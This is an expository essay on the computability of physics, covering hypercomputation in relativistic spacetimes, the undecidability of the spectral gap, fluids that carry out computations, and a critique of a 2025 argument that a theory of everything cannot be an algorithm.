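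For a single atom, the actual history is computable too, because it is either 0s forever or some number of 0s followed by 1s forever. The same is true of any finite lump of radioactive material, because it eventually runs out of atoms to decay. To get an uncomputable history, the experimenter has to put in a fresh atom every ten minutes and write 1 if it decays in that time and 0 if it doesn't. According to quantum mechanics, the bits are then independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

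If this goes on forever, the series is uncomputable with probability one. The proof has to use the probabilities of the bits, because a random process might favour the computable series even though there are more series of bits than programs. One can number the programs that print endless series, starting from 1, and compare the first 20 + k bits of the data with the output of program k. They agree with probability 1/2^(20+k). These probabilities add up to 1/2²⁰ over all k, so the chance that any program prints the whole series is less than one in a million. Replacing 20 with a larger number makes this limit as small as one likes, so the probability must be zero.

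The theory of decay nevertheless satisfies the derivation and prediction claims, because a program can calculate the probability of any finite series of bits, and the theory determines nothing else about them. If the bits are random, as quantum mechanics implies, the only false version of the world claim is the one on which a program could print the world's actual history. In some interpretations, hidden variables determine the bits, so they are not random. Examining the bits could not settle the matter, because every finite record is computable.

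Whether such a series refutes Szudzik's 2020 hypothesis depends on what counts as a result. Suppose each report gives an atom's number and its bit. If only one such series ever runs, and only the reports that actually occur count, a program that listed the reports could find the bit for atom n by waiting for n to appear. The reports are then recursively enumerable only if the series is computable, which it almost certainly isn't. If experimenters can repeat the whole series without limit, both possible reports will almost certainly occur for every n, and a program can list them all. The hypothesis survives only if it covers possible results as well as actual ones.

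### Why random bits do not make a computer

No program can produce the detector's output, so the detector might seem to be a computer more powerful than any Turing machine. Szudzik considers a noisy detector that may show either 0 or 1 at any time, regardless of its earlier readings. In one of its possible histories, the nth reading is 1 exactly when the nth program halts. People in that history who consulted the detector to learn whether a program halts would always get the right answer.

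But they would have no reason to trust it. For every question, the same laws also allow the detector to show the other answer, and the probability that the first 100 readings are all correct is 1/2¹⁰⁰. Szudzik's definition of calculating a function therefore excludes the detector, because it requires the output to be right in every state in which the machine has received the input and finished. The detector also fails Piccinini's criteria because nobody can specify in advance which function it computes, or get the same answers by running it again.

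Turing remarked in 1950 that a machine with a random element can do more than one without, but such a machine cannot reliably compute more. Suppose a program that uses random bits answered every halting question correctly with a probability of at least 2/3. An ordinary program could then add up the probabilities of the random series that lead to each answer, as in the proof that no program can imitate a coin that lands heads with probability K. The answer whose total exceeded 1/2 would be the right one. The ordinary program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such machine exists.

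The argument works because a program can calculate the probabilities. It would fail for a machine that could actually toss the K coin, because enough tosses would give K to any desired accuracy, with an arbitrarily small risk of error, and so reveal which programs halt. Randomness therefore doesn't help compute new functions as long as the probabilities are computable, as they are in the theory of radioactive decay.

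### A measurement that would solve the halting problem

In 1997 the physicist Michael Nielsen argued that quantum mechanics conflicts with the Church-Turing thesis in a different way. In quantum mechanics, an operator represents each quantity that one might measure, and textbooks usually assume that every operator of the right mathematical kind represents a possible measurement. Nielsen considered a system with states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, such as light of one frequency in a box, where the number x is the number of photons. He then defined the operator

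ĥ = h(0)|0⟩⟨0| + h(1)|1⟩⟨1| + h(2)|2⟩⟨2| + …,

where h(x) is 1 if program x halts and 0 if it doesn't. A measurement of ĥ on a box with x photons would give the value h(x). To find out whether program 7 halts, one would prepare seven photons and make the measurement. Nielsen concluded that either the Church-Turing thesis needs revision or nature permits only some of the measurements that the textbooks allow, and he preferred to restrict the measurements.

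Timpson warns against using the original thesis to restrict physics in *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*, in response to arguments like this one. The evidence for the thesis concerns calculation by people and has no bearing on what a photon detector might do.

Timpson also doubts that Nielsen's measurement would be useful. Many devices could respond to the number of photons but use different tables to assign it a 0 or 1. An experimenter would already need to know which programs halt to pick out the device that measures ĥ. The same difficulty arises with Ziegler's comb, whose missing teeth encode the halting problem. The procedure as a whole is therefore not an effective method, even if the right device is available.

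Timpson (2006), in *Philosophical Aspects of Quantum Information Theory*, gives a milder reply, taking Nielsen to rely on the physical thesis. That thesis does conflict with the measurement, so the question is which has better support. Timpson suggests that a detailed, well-confirmed theory should normally prevail over a general claim about the same subject. For example, thermodynamics seemed to rule out small random fluctuations in heat and pressure, but the more detailed kinetic theory correctly predicted them. This default is sensible, but it favors quantum mechanics less strongly here than it seems to, because experiments have confirmed the theory for only a modest number of operators. They provide little support for the assumption that every operator represents a measurement someone could make.

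### An infinite computation in a finite time

Hypercomputation means computing a function that no Turing machine can compute. The simplest imaginary hypercomputer takes half a minute over its first step, a quarter of a minute over its second, and so on, so after one minute it has completed infinitely many steps. If it has spent that minute running a program and has not reported that the program halted, the program never halts. In 2001, E. B. Davies described how a machine might achieve this in Newtonian mechanics by building a smaller and faster copy of itself, which builds a still smaller and faster one, but pointed out that this is impossible in our universe because matter consists of atoms.

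General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, offers a way to fit in infinitely many steps without speeding up the computer. Two travellers who part and meet again may find that different amounts of time have passed. In certain solutions of Einstein's equations, the difference can be infinite. Physicists call these Malament-Hogarth spacetimes, after David Malament and Mark Hogarth, who developed an idea of Itamar Pitowsky's. Such a spacetime contains an endless path and an event q that a signal from any point on the path can reach. A traveller who starts where the path starts can reach q in a finite time by their own clock.

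John Earman and John Norton gave a simple example in 1993. They took ordinary flat spacetime and multiplied all distances and times by a factor that is 1 in most places but grows without limit near one point, which they then removed. A path towards the missing point lasts forever, but a traveller can go round the point in a finite time.

To find out whether a program halts, the traveller would proceed as follows:

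1. Set a computer to run the program and to send a signal if it halts.
2. Send the computer along the endless path.
3. Travel to q.
4. If a signal has arrived, the program halts. If none has, it never halts.

The traveller, unlike someone waiting beside an ordinary computer, can learn something from the absence of a signal, because at q the computer's entire endless run is in the traveller's past. The same method would settle Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The computer would test the even numbers in turn and send a signal if it found an exception.

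This would not refute the original Church-Turing thesis, since an effective method has to reach its result in a finite number of steps. But if people could really use such a system, it would refute even the modest physical thesis.

### Physical objections

One objection is that in a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, the complete state of the world at one moment does not determine everything that happens later, so something unpredictable might reach q and look like a signal from the computer. Earman and Norton also pointed out that light from the computer gains energy on the way. If the computer sent a pulse every second, the traveller would receive infinitely many pulses in a finite time, at ever shorter intervals and with ever more energy. Sending at most one signal avoids the endless stream, but for any given receiver, a signal sent late enough would arrive with enough energy to destroy it.

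Gábor Etesi and István Németi replied in 2002 that a suitable region may exist in our own universe. A rotating black hole has an outer horizon, from which nothing can return, and an inner horizon. In the standard mathematical description, a traveller who falls through the outer horizon reaches the inner one in a finite time, and on the way can receive signals from the whole infinite future of a computer that stays outside. Both can move in free fall, so neither needs an endless supply of fuel. Astronomers have good evidence that huge rotating black holes exist, though the one at the centre of our galaxy is about 26,000 light years away.

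The computer also needs unlimited memory. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many possible states, so if it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated one and will loop forever. An ordinary computer could detect this by counting steps, so infinite time is useless without infinite memory, and the extra memory has to be made of something physical.

Tim Button argued in 2009 that a machine that runs forever will break down with probability one, because if it has a fixed chance of a fatal fault each century, its chance of surviving n centuries approaches zero as n grows. A signal from the computer would still tell the traveller that the program had halted, but silence could mean either that the program never halts or that the machine broke first. Andréka and colleagues responded in 2018 by proposing a growing colony of machines that copy and correct one another.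 If the chance of losing the whole colony is one in a thousand in the first century and halves with each century after that, the total risk over all time is at most two in a thousand. This answers Button's objection, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it worsens the problem of needing unlimited resources.

### What quantum effects do to the scheme

General relativity does not include quantum effects, which may prevent the infinite speed-up. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) calculate how large a time advantage a traveller can gain in several spacetimes. They define this advantage, α, as the time that passes for the computer divided by the time that passes for the traveller.

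In flat spacetime, the traveller gains by accelerating away while the computer drifts freely to the place where they meet again. With units in which light has speed 1, an acceleration a for a time τ gives

α = sinh(aτ/2) / (aτ/2).

For example, an acceleration slightly below gravity at the Earth's surface would give the computer about 22,000 years in 20 years of the traveller's time. A greater acceleration would give it more. But quantum field theory implies that empty space feels warm to anyone who accelerates, at a temperature proportional to the acceleration (the Unruh effect). If the traveller can survive temperatures up to T, then in suitable units the logarithm of α is at most πTτ.

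Borsten and Kim find limits of a similar form elsewhere. Anti-de Sitter space, a universe with a negative cosmological constant, is a Malament-Hogarth spacetime, so its geometry allows an infinite time advantage. However, the computer has to accelerate forever, and it is therefore surrounded by warm radiation at a temperature T. Most of the particles are harmless, but there is always a small chance of a very energetic one. If a particle of energy E is enough to destroy the computer, the computer's expected lifetime is of the order of e^(E/T). When E is 100 times T, this lifetime is enormous but finite, at about 10⁴³ units of time.

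A rotating black hole slowly evaporates by giving off Hawking radiation, so it will not last for the computer's infinite future. Giving the hole some kind of charge that the radiation cannot carry away might preserve it, but the swampland conjectures, which are proposed conditions on any theory that fits with quantum gravity, would rule this out. One could also feed the hole with radiation at its own temperature, but that radiation would eventually destroy the computer.

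The traveller could still gain a very large finite advantage in a single fall, because a faster fall takes less of the traveller's time. If the traveller could pass through the inner horizon and repeat the fall in another region, the advantage would exceed the general limit that Borsten and Kim propose. They exclude this using a principle of Netta Engelhardt and Gary Horowitz, which implies that the inner horizon burns up anyone who tries to cross it. They need the same principle for black holes with the greatest possible rotation or charge, because these have zero temperature and do not heat the computer.

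The case against black-hole hypercomputers is therefore strong but incomplete. The heat follows from well-established theory, but the swampland conjectures and the principle about inner horizons remain unproved. Borsten and Kim examine a series of examples rather than proving a theorem about all Malament-Hogarth spacetimes. They also leave out travellers made purely of information, moving at the speed of light. Their estimate of the computer's lifetime assumes that a fixed amount of energy would destroy it, which would not hold for a colony that becomes harder to destroy as it grows.

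The colony's memory would be limited, however. In 1981 Jacob Bekenstein proposed a bound on the information in a body, which is at most proportional to the body's size multiplied by its energy. A body one metre across with a mass of one kilogram could store no more than about 10⁴³ bits. To have unlimited memory, the colony would have to grow without limit in size or energy, and do so without disturbing the nearby black hole. The bound also supports Gandy's assumption that machines have finite information density, although it does not imply that nature consists of separate parts.

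None of this prevents a very large finite speed-up. According to the formula for flat spacetime, a traveller who could survive nothing hotter than room temperature could gain a factor of about e^(10¹⁴) in one second, if they could also survive an acceleration more than 10²¹ times Earth's gravity. But a finite speed-up does not make any new functions computable, since an ordinary computer could do the same work in a longer time.

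### One theory at a time

Ziegler attributes many disputes about hypercomputation to asking what "nature" permits. He proposes asking instead what each physical theory permits. Anyone who claims that the physical thesis is true or false should name the theory and specify how the input enters the system and how one reads the output. Critics who find a proposed device unrealistic should ask the question again for a better theory. As with the comb, Ziegler counts only devices that one could construct within the theory.

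Old theories of astronomy differ in whether a program can decide questions about how bodies move. In a simplified version of Aristotle's astronomy, the planets move round the Earth in circles at constant, rational speeds. Suppose one planet stands still, a second passes it at times 1, 4, 7 and so on, and a third passes it at times 0, 6, 12 and so on. The three never line up, because the third planet's times are all multiples of 3 and the second planet's are all one more than a multiple of 3. A program can always decide whether such planets will line up by calculating greatest common divisors. In Newton's theory, no program can decide whether one of a group of bodies will eventually escape to infinity, at least if the program receives the starting positions as ever better approximations. Ziegler warns that with inputs of this kind, a discontinuity alone can make a question undecidable, as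 it does for the step function.

Borsten and Kim likewise treat the physical thesis as a separate claim for each theory, which may be true for one and false for another. General relativity alone seems to permit hypercomputation, at least if one assumes a suitable spacetime. Ziegler's requirement makes even this less certain, because the standard solution for a rotating black hole describes one that has always existed, and a black hole that forms from a collapsing star may not have the same inner structure. When quantum effects are included, the scheme fails in every case that Borsten and Kim examine, though in some cases only if the conjectures are true.

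We can still ask whether the world is computable by asking whether the theory that turns out to be true of everything is computable. Until physicists have such a theory, a result about hypercomputation in an existing theory is evidence about the world only if that theory is accurate in the conditions where the device would have to work. For the black-hole computer, those conditions include the region near the inner horizon, where physicists have little reason to trust general relativity on its own.

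## Unanswerable questions in computable theories: the spectral gap and fluid flow

Some questions in physical theories can't be answered by any program, even when the theories don't involve black holes. A program can simulate a Turing machine for any given number of steps, but no program can determine for every machine whether it ever stops. Svozil points out that the same kind of question arises about any physical device that can simulate a universal Turing machine. Physicists and mathematicians have since found such questions in the quantum theory of materials and in the equations of fluid flow.

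### The spectral gap

Physicists often model a material as a lattice of particles that interact only with their nearest neighbours, in the same way everywhere. Each particle has a fixed number of basic states (an electron's spin has two). A few small matrices describe the interactions and determine one very large matrix, the Hamiltonian, whose eigenvalues are the possible energies of the whole lattice. The state with the lowest energy is the ground state, and the spectral gap is the difference between its energy and the next one up. In a material with a gap, distant parts are usually almost independent at low temperatures. The gap closes when a material changes from one quantum phase to another.

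A program can compute the gap of any finite lattice to any accuracy, but physicists usually want to know what happens as the lattice grows without limit. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf call a model gapped if every large enough lattice has a single ground state and a gap above some fixed positive number. They call it gapless if the energies just above the ground state merge into a continuous range. Some models are neither, but every model used in the proof is one or the other.

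For every whole number n, the proof constructs interactions on a two-dimensional square lattice. If a certain universal Turing machine halts on input n, the model has a gap of at least 1. If the machine never halts, the model is gapless. A program that could always determine from the interactions whether the model has a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

### A Turing machine in the interactions

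A computation happens in time, whereas a ground state does not change. Richard Feynman had suggested a way round this, which is to use a quantum state that combines all the moments of a computation:

(|0⟩|ψ₀⟩ + |1⟩|ψ₁⟩ + … + |T−1⟩|ψ_(T−1)⟩)/√T.

In each term, the first part is a clock reading and the second is the state of the machine and its tape at that time. Each step of a Turing machine changes only what is near its head, so interactions between neighbours can enforce the machine's rules. Daniel Gottesman and Sandy Irani found interactions for a line of particles for which this combined state is the ground state, with energy 0.

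The rest of the construction has four parts:

1. **The input.** The matrices have a fixed size, but n can be arbitrarily large. One matrix entry therefore contains an angle whose binary digits are the digits of n. The encoded computation begins with a quantum algorithm that writes these digits on the tape, and the universal machine then runs on them.
2. **A penalty for halting.** An extra interaction adds energy if the machine reaches its halting state. The ground-state energy then rises, but only by an amount of order 1/T². For a computation of 1,000 steps this is about a millionth, and it vanishes as the computation gets longer.
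3. **Many copies.** To add up these small penalties, the lattice also contains a layer of tiles that Raphael Robinson designed. They fit together only in a pattern that never repeats and that contains squares of ever larger sizes. One edge of each square is the tape for a separate copy of the machine. If the machine halts, every square above a certain size contributes a small amount of energy, and the number of such squares grows with the area of the lattice. The total energy then grows without limit. If the machine never halts, the total stays below zero, after a constant adjustment for the squares that are too small to hold the input.
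4. **The gap.** Each particle gets one additional state, which lets the whole lattice have a simple state of energy 0. The lattice also contains a standard gapless system, whose continuous range of energies starts at the energy of the computation layer. If the machine never halts, this range includes the lowest energies, and the model is gapless. If it halts, the range moves up out of the way and leaves the simple state with a gap above it.

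### One-dimensional chains

The tiles do not work in one dimension. Along a line, once a tile appears a second time, whatever followed it the first time can follow it again, so no finite set of tiles can force a pattern that never repeats. Physicists also have very good numerical methods for chains, which was another reason to expect them to be easier. Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues nevertheless proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018, published in 2020) that the problem is undecidable for chains too.

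Their construction uses marker states to divide the chain into segments, each containing its own copy of the machine. Every marker raises the energy by 1/2, and every segment lowers it by slightly more than 1/2. For a segment of w particles, the net reduction is at most 1/2^(2^w). The penalty now applies to copies that run out of tape before they halt, and it is larger than the net reduction. If the machine never halts, dividing the chain never lowers its energy, and the gap is at least 1. If it halts, the chain can lower its energy by dividing into segments just long enough for the machine to finish. The total energy then falls without limit as the chain grows, and the chain becomes gapless.

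The surplus is so small that the change could be unobservable even for a short computation. If the machine needed ten particles, each segment would lower the energy by at most 2^(−1024), or about 10^(−308). Lowering it by 1 would take more than 10³⁰⁸ segments, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

### Finite samples and small errors

A real piece of material is finite, so a program could in principle compute its gap. The undecidable question concerns the infinite lattice, which physicists use because it is usually simpler than a large finite one and behaves almost identically. The theorem implies that no program can determine, for every model, how large a lattice must be before it behaves like the infinite one. If a program could, one could compute the gap at that size and learn whether the machine halts. Some of the two-dimensional models look gapless at every size up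 to an enormous threshold, then have a gap of 1. Physicists routinely extrapolate from small lattices to large ones in simulations, so their results cannot always be correct.

Extrapolation can also be difficult for models that nobody designed to be difficult. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of magnetic particles on the kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence for a gap, but later ones found signs that there is none, and the question is still open. This shows why a guaranteed bound would be useful, though it does not suggest that the question is undecidable.

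Xu and colleagues found a way to compute upper bounds on the gap by changing its definition. The earlier proofs concern finite lattices with edges, and states near an edge can close the gap even if the interior has one. They define a bulk gap as the minimum energy needed to create a local disturbance in an infinite material. To test whether the gap could be as large as γ, a program checks whether any consistent set of average values in a small region would allow it. If none would, the gap is smaller than γ. Testing larger and larger regions gives upper bounds that converge to the true gap. For the kagome model, they proved that the gap is at most 0.94 times the interaction strength.

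No program can produce lower bounds that converge in the same way for every material. This is the reverse of the situation with the number K, which a program can approximate only from below. It also means the undecidability does not come from the edges.

The undecidability may, however, come from an unrealistically exact choice of interactions. In the one-dimensional construction, the energy penalty for a marker has to be exactly 1/2. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) increase this penalty by a small amount ε and prove that a program can then decide, for any chain in the family, whether it has a gap. If ε is one billionth, it exceeds the surplus from any segment of five or more particles. Longer segments can then no longer lower the energy, so a program has to check only chains up to about that length. Xu and colleagues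 report that their own construction is also sensitive to small changes. Nobody knows whether the two-dimensional construction is, or whether any undecidable family would remain undecidable under all small errors in its interactions.

Even without such a change, an experimenter could not identify a model in the two-dimensional family by measuring its interactions. The interactions encode the input n as the digits of an angle, and any measurement of that angle has a margin of error that includes the angles for infinitely many other inputs.

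### Why single cases can still have answers

For each material in these families, some program prints the right answer, just as one does for each halting question. The theorem rules out only a single program that gives the right answer for every material.

The prediction claim therefore holds if each prediction is about whether one material has a gap. It fails for a number that combines these answers, such as the sum of 1/3ⁿ over every n whose two-dimensional model has a gap. Quantum theory determines this sum, but no program can compute it, for the same reason that no program can compute K. The sum has no known use, and measuring it would require infinitely many materials, each infinitely large.

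Cubitt and colleagues also prove that any consistent axioms that a program can list leave open whether some particular model has a gap. As with the upper bounds on K, the obstacle is proving that a machine never halts. If the axioms are sound, the machine never halts in any case they leave open, and in the two-dimensional family this means that the model is gapless.

Cubitt and colleagues could not show that any of the famous open problems about gaps is of this kind, and one of their examples has since been solved. In 1983 Duncan Haldane predicted a gap in a chain of magnetic particles with spin 1, each of which has three basic states and tends to point the opposite way to its neighbours. In simulations, the gap is about 0.41 in units of the interaction strength. An AI system at OpenAI found the first proof in September 2026, and Lu (2026), in *Bridging Gaps with Tensor Networks*, checked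 it and formalised it in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof shows that every closed ring with an even number of particles, from 2,304 upwards, has a gap of more than 0.0038.

The proof gets from finite calculations to rings of unlimited length, which extrapolation cannot do reliably. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes the method. At any temperature, the ring has some probability of being in each of its energy states. The sum of the squares of these probabilities, called the purity, is 1 if the ring is certain to be in one state. Halving the temperature squares all the probabilities, apart from a common factor, which makes the likeliest states likelier still. If the purity is P, its distance from 1 afterwards is at most

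(1 − P)²/(2P²).

A purity of 0.9 therefore rises to at least 0.993 after one halving and at least 0.9999 after two. A second quantity moves closer to 1 in the same way when the ring's length doubles, and exact equations connect the two quantities. If a computer shows that both are close enough to 1 for some short ring, they must stay close to 1 as the ring grows and cools, which is possible only if there is a gap.

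This does not conflict with the undecidability theorem, because the test may fail for another model, and failure does not show whether that model has a gap. Lu used the test to prove gaps in seven more chains and ladders, and *A uniform Haldane gap bound for the spin-1 Heisenberg chain* (2026) adds a variant with an extra term in the energy. Undecidability means that no such list of methods will cover every case.

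### Fluids that carry out computations

Whether a material has a spectral gap is a question about an infinite system, but questions about the long-term behaviour of a single moving particle can also be undecidable. Christopher Moore showed in 1990 that a particle moving in three dimensions can imitate a universal Turing machine, so even someone who knows its exact starting position cannot always predict what it will eventually do.

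Moore stored a machine's tape in the digits of two coordinates. For example, the digits of x can be the symbols from the machine's head rightwards, and the digits of y the symbols to its left, starting with the nearest. If x is 0.527 and y is 0.31, and the machine replaces the 5 with an 8 and moves right, x becomes 0.27 and y becomes 0.831. Whenever the machine makes this step, x changes to 10x − 5 and y to (y + 8)/10. The step stretches a region of the plane tenfold in one direction and squeezes it tenfold in the other, which leaves its area unchanged. One more digit can store the machine's internal state. The complete rule must never send two different points to the same place, so the construction uses a machine that records its own history and can therefore run backwards.

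Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas used this idea to build a computer from a fluid that obeys the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2025) explain the construction in *Universality in Computable Dynamical Systems*. It starts with a rule of Moore's kind that moves the points of a disc without changing areas. The fluid circulates so that every particle that leaves the disc returns at the point the rule specifies, and each circuit carries out one step of the computation. A theorem of John Etnyre and Robert Ghrist lets one choose distances in the surrounding space so that this motion satisfies the Euler equations. The fluid therefore moves in a specially designed curved space.

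To find out whether the machine halts with a given output, one chooses a starting point for a particle and asks whether the particle ever enters a certain region. The definition in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) requires that a program can compute both the starting point and the region. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) shows that one can often read infinitely many different computations into the same motion by changing how one interprets its states, so an uncomputable interpretation could itself be the source of the uncomputability. The definition rules this out, because the uncomputability cannot come from the choice of region or from the starting point, as it does when an angle with uncomputable digits keeps doubling. A program can follow the particle as accurately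 as one likes for any length of time and can confirm that it has entered the region, but it cannot always establish that the particle never will.

Viscosity does not prevent such computations. Dyhr and colleagues found steady flows for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include viscosity, in certain curved spaces. In these flows the viscous term is zero everywhere, so the same motion is a solution for any viscosity. In October 2026 OpenAI released a construction in a flat space, a box in which fluid that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite one. As Xie describes it, one first designs a flow that carries out the computation, then calculates the force needed to produce it. The fluid starts at rest, the force is smooth and stops changing after one unit of time, and a marked particle enters a fixed region if and only if the machine halts.

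Part of the interest in fluid computers came from Terence Tao, who suggested using one to show that the speed of a fluid can become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that this can happen under a smooth force, using a shrinking vortex rather than a fluid computer.

All these constructions need exact positions. In a disc one metre across, the 32nd binary digit of a coordinate represents a distance of about a quarter of a billionth of a metre, roughly the spacing of water molecules. A fluid made of molecules therefore has room for only a few dozen symbols of tape in each direction. Because the machine's memory is limited, a program can determine whether it halts. Each step that stretches the disc also enlarges any small error in position.

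So these theorems don't rule out predicting a real fluid's behavior to finite accuracy over a finite time. They do show that even when a program can compute the solutions of equations step by step, there may be no general method for deciding whether something will ever happen in those solutions.

### Computable but not feasible

Limited memory and computing time restrict predictions about finite systems much more than undecidability does. A full description of the quantum state of 50 two-level particles requires 2⁵⁰ complex numbers, one for each combination of levels. At 16 bytes each, they fill about 18 petabytes, or 18 million gigabytes. With 60 particles they fill about 18 exabytes, a thousand times as much, and with 300 there are more numbers than atoms in the observable universe. The rules for calculating with these numbers are explicit, and a Turing machine could follow them.

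The Church-Turing thesis has no bearing on this problem, because the definition of an effective method puts no limit on time or paper. Computer scientists usually call a method feasible if it runs in polynomial time, a standard known as the Cobham-Edmonds thesis. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰. The standard is only a rough guide, since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but would also be impractical.

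Feasibility also depends on finding a good method. Xie reports that OpenAI's October 2026 release includes a proof that two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^(9/4) steps when n is large enough, compared with n³ for the school method. But the matrices for 50 two-level particles have 2⁵⁰ rows, so multiplying two of them would still take about 7 × 10³³ steps, or more than 200 million years at 10¹⁸ steps a second. The proof also does not supply a practical algorithm or say how large the matrices must be before the new method would be faster.

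Calculations can often avoid such matrices. For a chain with a gap, the ground state has a much shorter approximate description, called a matrix product state, which assigns a few small matrices to each particle. With 100 × 100 matrices, a chain of 50 two-level particles needs about a million numbers, or 16 megabytes. A proven algorithm finds the ground states of gapped chains in a feasible number of steps, although no program can determine for every chain whether it has a gap.

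Bausch and colleagues note that approximating the ground-state energy of a general chain, which may have no gap, is QMA-hard. A fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose positive answers a quantum computer can check quickly with the help of a suitable quantum state. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Another result in the October 2026 release shows that ground states of gapped two-dimensional square lattices also have short descriptions, at least when the interactions involve only single particles and nearest neighbours. The proof establishes that these descriptions exist but does not give a fast way to find them.

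A quantum computer with 50 two-level components can hold such a state without writing down its 2⁵⁰ numbers. But measuring the components yields only 50 bits and destroys the state, so one has to prepare it again before each new measurement. The quantum computer is useful when a prediction depends on a few averages that a moderate number of runs can estimate.

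## The 2025 argument that a theory of everything cannot be an algorithm

Physicists usually treat the undecidability of the spectral gap as a limit on what they can predict. *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using such results to argue that no algorithm can be a complete theory of everything and that the universe therefore cannot be a computer simulation. The paper rejects the world claim by appealing to theorems about what formal systems can prove.

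### The argument

The authors expect the final theory to be a theory of quantum gravity in which space and time emerge from something more basic. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a theory is a formal system F. It has a first-order language with symbols for quantum states, curvature and so on, a set of axioms that a program can list, and effective rules of inference.
2. F is consistent and can express arithmetic.
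3. By theorems of Gödel, Tarski and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, F leaves some truths unproved. These include physical facts, such as the microstate of a particular black hole (the exact state of its smallest constituents).
4. A complete theory therefore also needs a truth predicate T, which applies to truths that F cannot prove and whose axioms no program can list.
5. T is part of nature, just as curved geometry is.
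6. A simulation runs an algorithm, so it can reproduce what F covers but must leave out what T adds.
7. The universe is therefore not a simulation.

The first premise treats a theory as the Budapest group treats special relativity, and one can grant it for the sake of argument.

The second premise needs a better defence than it usually gets. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and universal physics theories* (2019), people commonly argue that Gödel's theorem applies to arithmetic and that physics uses arithmetic, while opponents reply that physics uses geometry, which is a different case. The opponents have a point, because Tarski's elementary theory of the real numbers can prove that 7 × 8 = 56 and yet is complete. It is complete because it cannot single out the whole numbers from the other real numbers. So it is not enough to say, as Faizal and colleagues do, that physicists must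 be able to calculate with the theory. But a theory with the sine function can single out the whole numbers, as the values of x ≥ 0 where sin(πx) = 0. It is hard to imagine a quantum theory without waves, so the premise is probably true.

### The three theorems

Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, and Barkley Rosser gave it its usual form in 1936. It applies to any consistent theory that can prove some elementary facts about whole numbers and whose axioms an algorithm can list. Every such theory can neither prove nor disprove some sentence about whole numbers.

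Gödel coded sentences and proofs as numbers and constructed a sentence G that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G. If F proved G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and so prove that G is false. A consistent F therefore does not prove G, so G is true. The second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent F does not prove the arithmetical sentence that expresses F's consistency. This theorem needs slightly more arithmetic than the first, including proof by induction. In *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, the journalist Natalie Wolchover (2026) summarises Gödel's achievement as a proof that there can never be a mathematical "theory of everything".

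Tarski's theorem is that F cannot define truth for its own language if F is consistent and includes enough arithmetic. More precisely, the language has no formula True(x) such that F proves, for every sentence, that True holds of the sentence's code number if and only if the sentence holds. With such a formula, one could construct a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", and F would contradict itself. The theorem applies even when no program can list F's axioms, so it has no special connection with algorithms. A richer language can define truth for a poorer one, as set theory, whose axioms a program can list, does for arithmetic.

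Chaitin's theorem concerns the complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For every consistent theory with listable axioms and enough arithmetic, there is a number L such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity greater than L, even though all but finitely many strings do.

To see why, suppose a theory proved that a particular string has a complexity of more than a million bits. A program could then search through the theory's proofs until it found one like this, and print the string in it. If the instructions and axioms take 10,000 bits, the program needs only about 20 more to specify the number one million. So a program of about 10,020 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million.

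Faizal and colleagues misstate this theorem. They say that F cannot decide any sentence whose own complexity is above a certain bound. But if s is a string of a billion random bits, the sentence "s = s" almost certainly has a complexity of about a billion bits, and its proof is one line of logic. An earlier essay, *Quantum gravity cannot be both consistent and complete* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025), offers a proof of their version, but that proof treats the bound as a limit on the length of proofs, and formal systems have no such limit.

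The claim about black holes depends on this mistake. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ bits, so describing its microstate would typically take about that many bits. Under the paper's version of the theorem, F cannot prove a sentence this complex. Chaitin's actual theorem implies only that F cannot prove that the microstate lacks a much shorter description. It doesn't prevent F from proving which microstate results from a given earlier state. The microstate is also computable, because a program of slightly more than 10⁷⁷ bits can contain the description and print it.

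### Unprovable sentences and physical facts

The 2025 paper also states that Gödel sentences correspond to facts such as specific microstates. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, a self-published critique more thorough than most replies, objects that the paper provides no way to translate between the sentences and such facts. The paper defines the true sentences of F as those true of the whole numbers, but a sentence about curvature is not about whole numbers unless somebody first encodes curvature as numbers.

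Some physical questions do correspond to unprovable sentences. A program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can be encoded in a lattice of the kind Cubitt and colleagues constructed. If ZFC is consistent, the program never halts and the lattice has no spectral gap, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove that the gap is absent. *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) applies the same theorem to another property of many-particle quantum systems, whether the state of lowest energy also minimises the energy of every separate interaction.

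The lattice example depends on the lattice being infinite. If a program prints a result, the record of its steps is a proof that it does. So if a program can compute a theory's prediction for each experiment, and the theory's axioms include enough arithmetic to describe programs, then the axioms prove every one of those predictions. The axioms can fail to prove a true sentence only if it generalises over infinitely many cases, as does the sentence that a program never halts.

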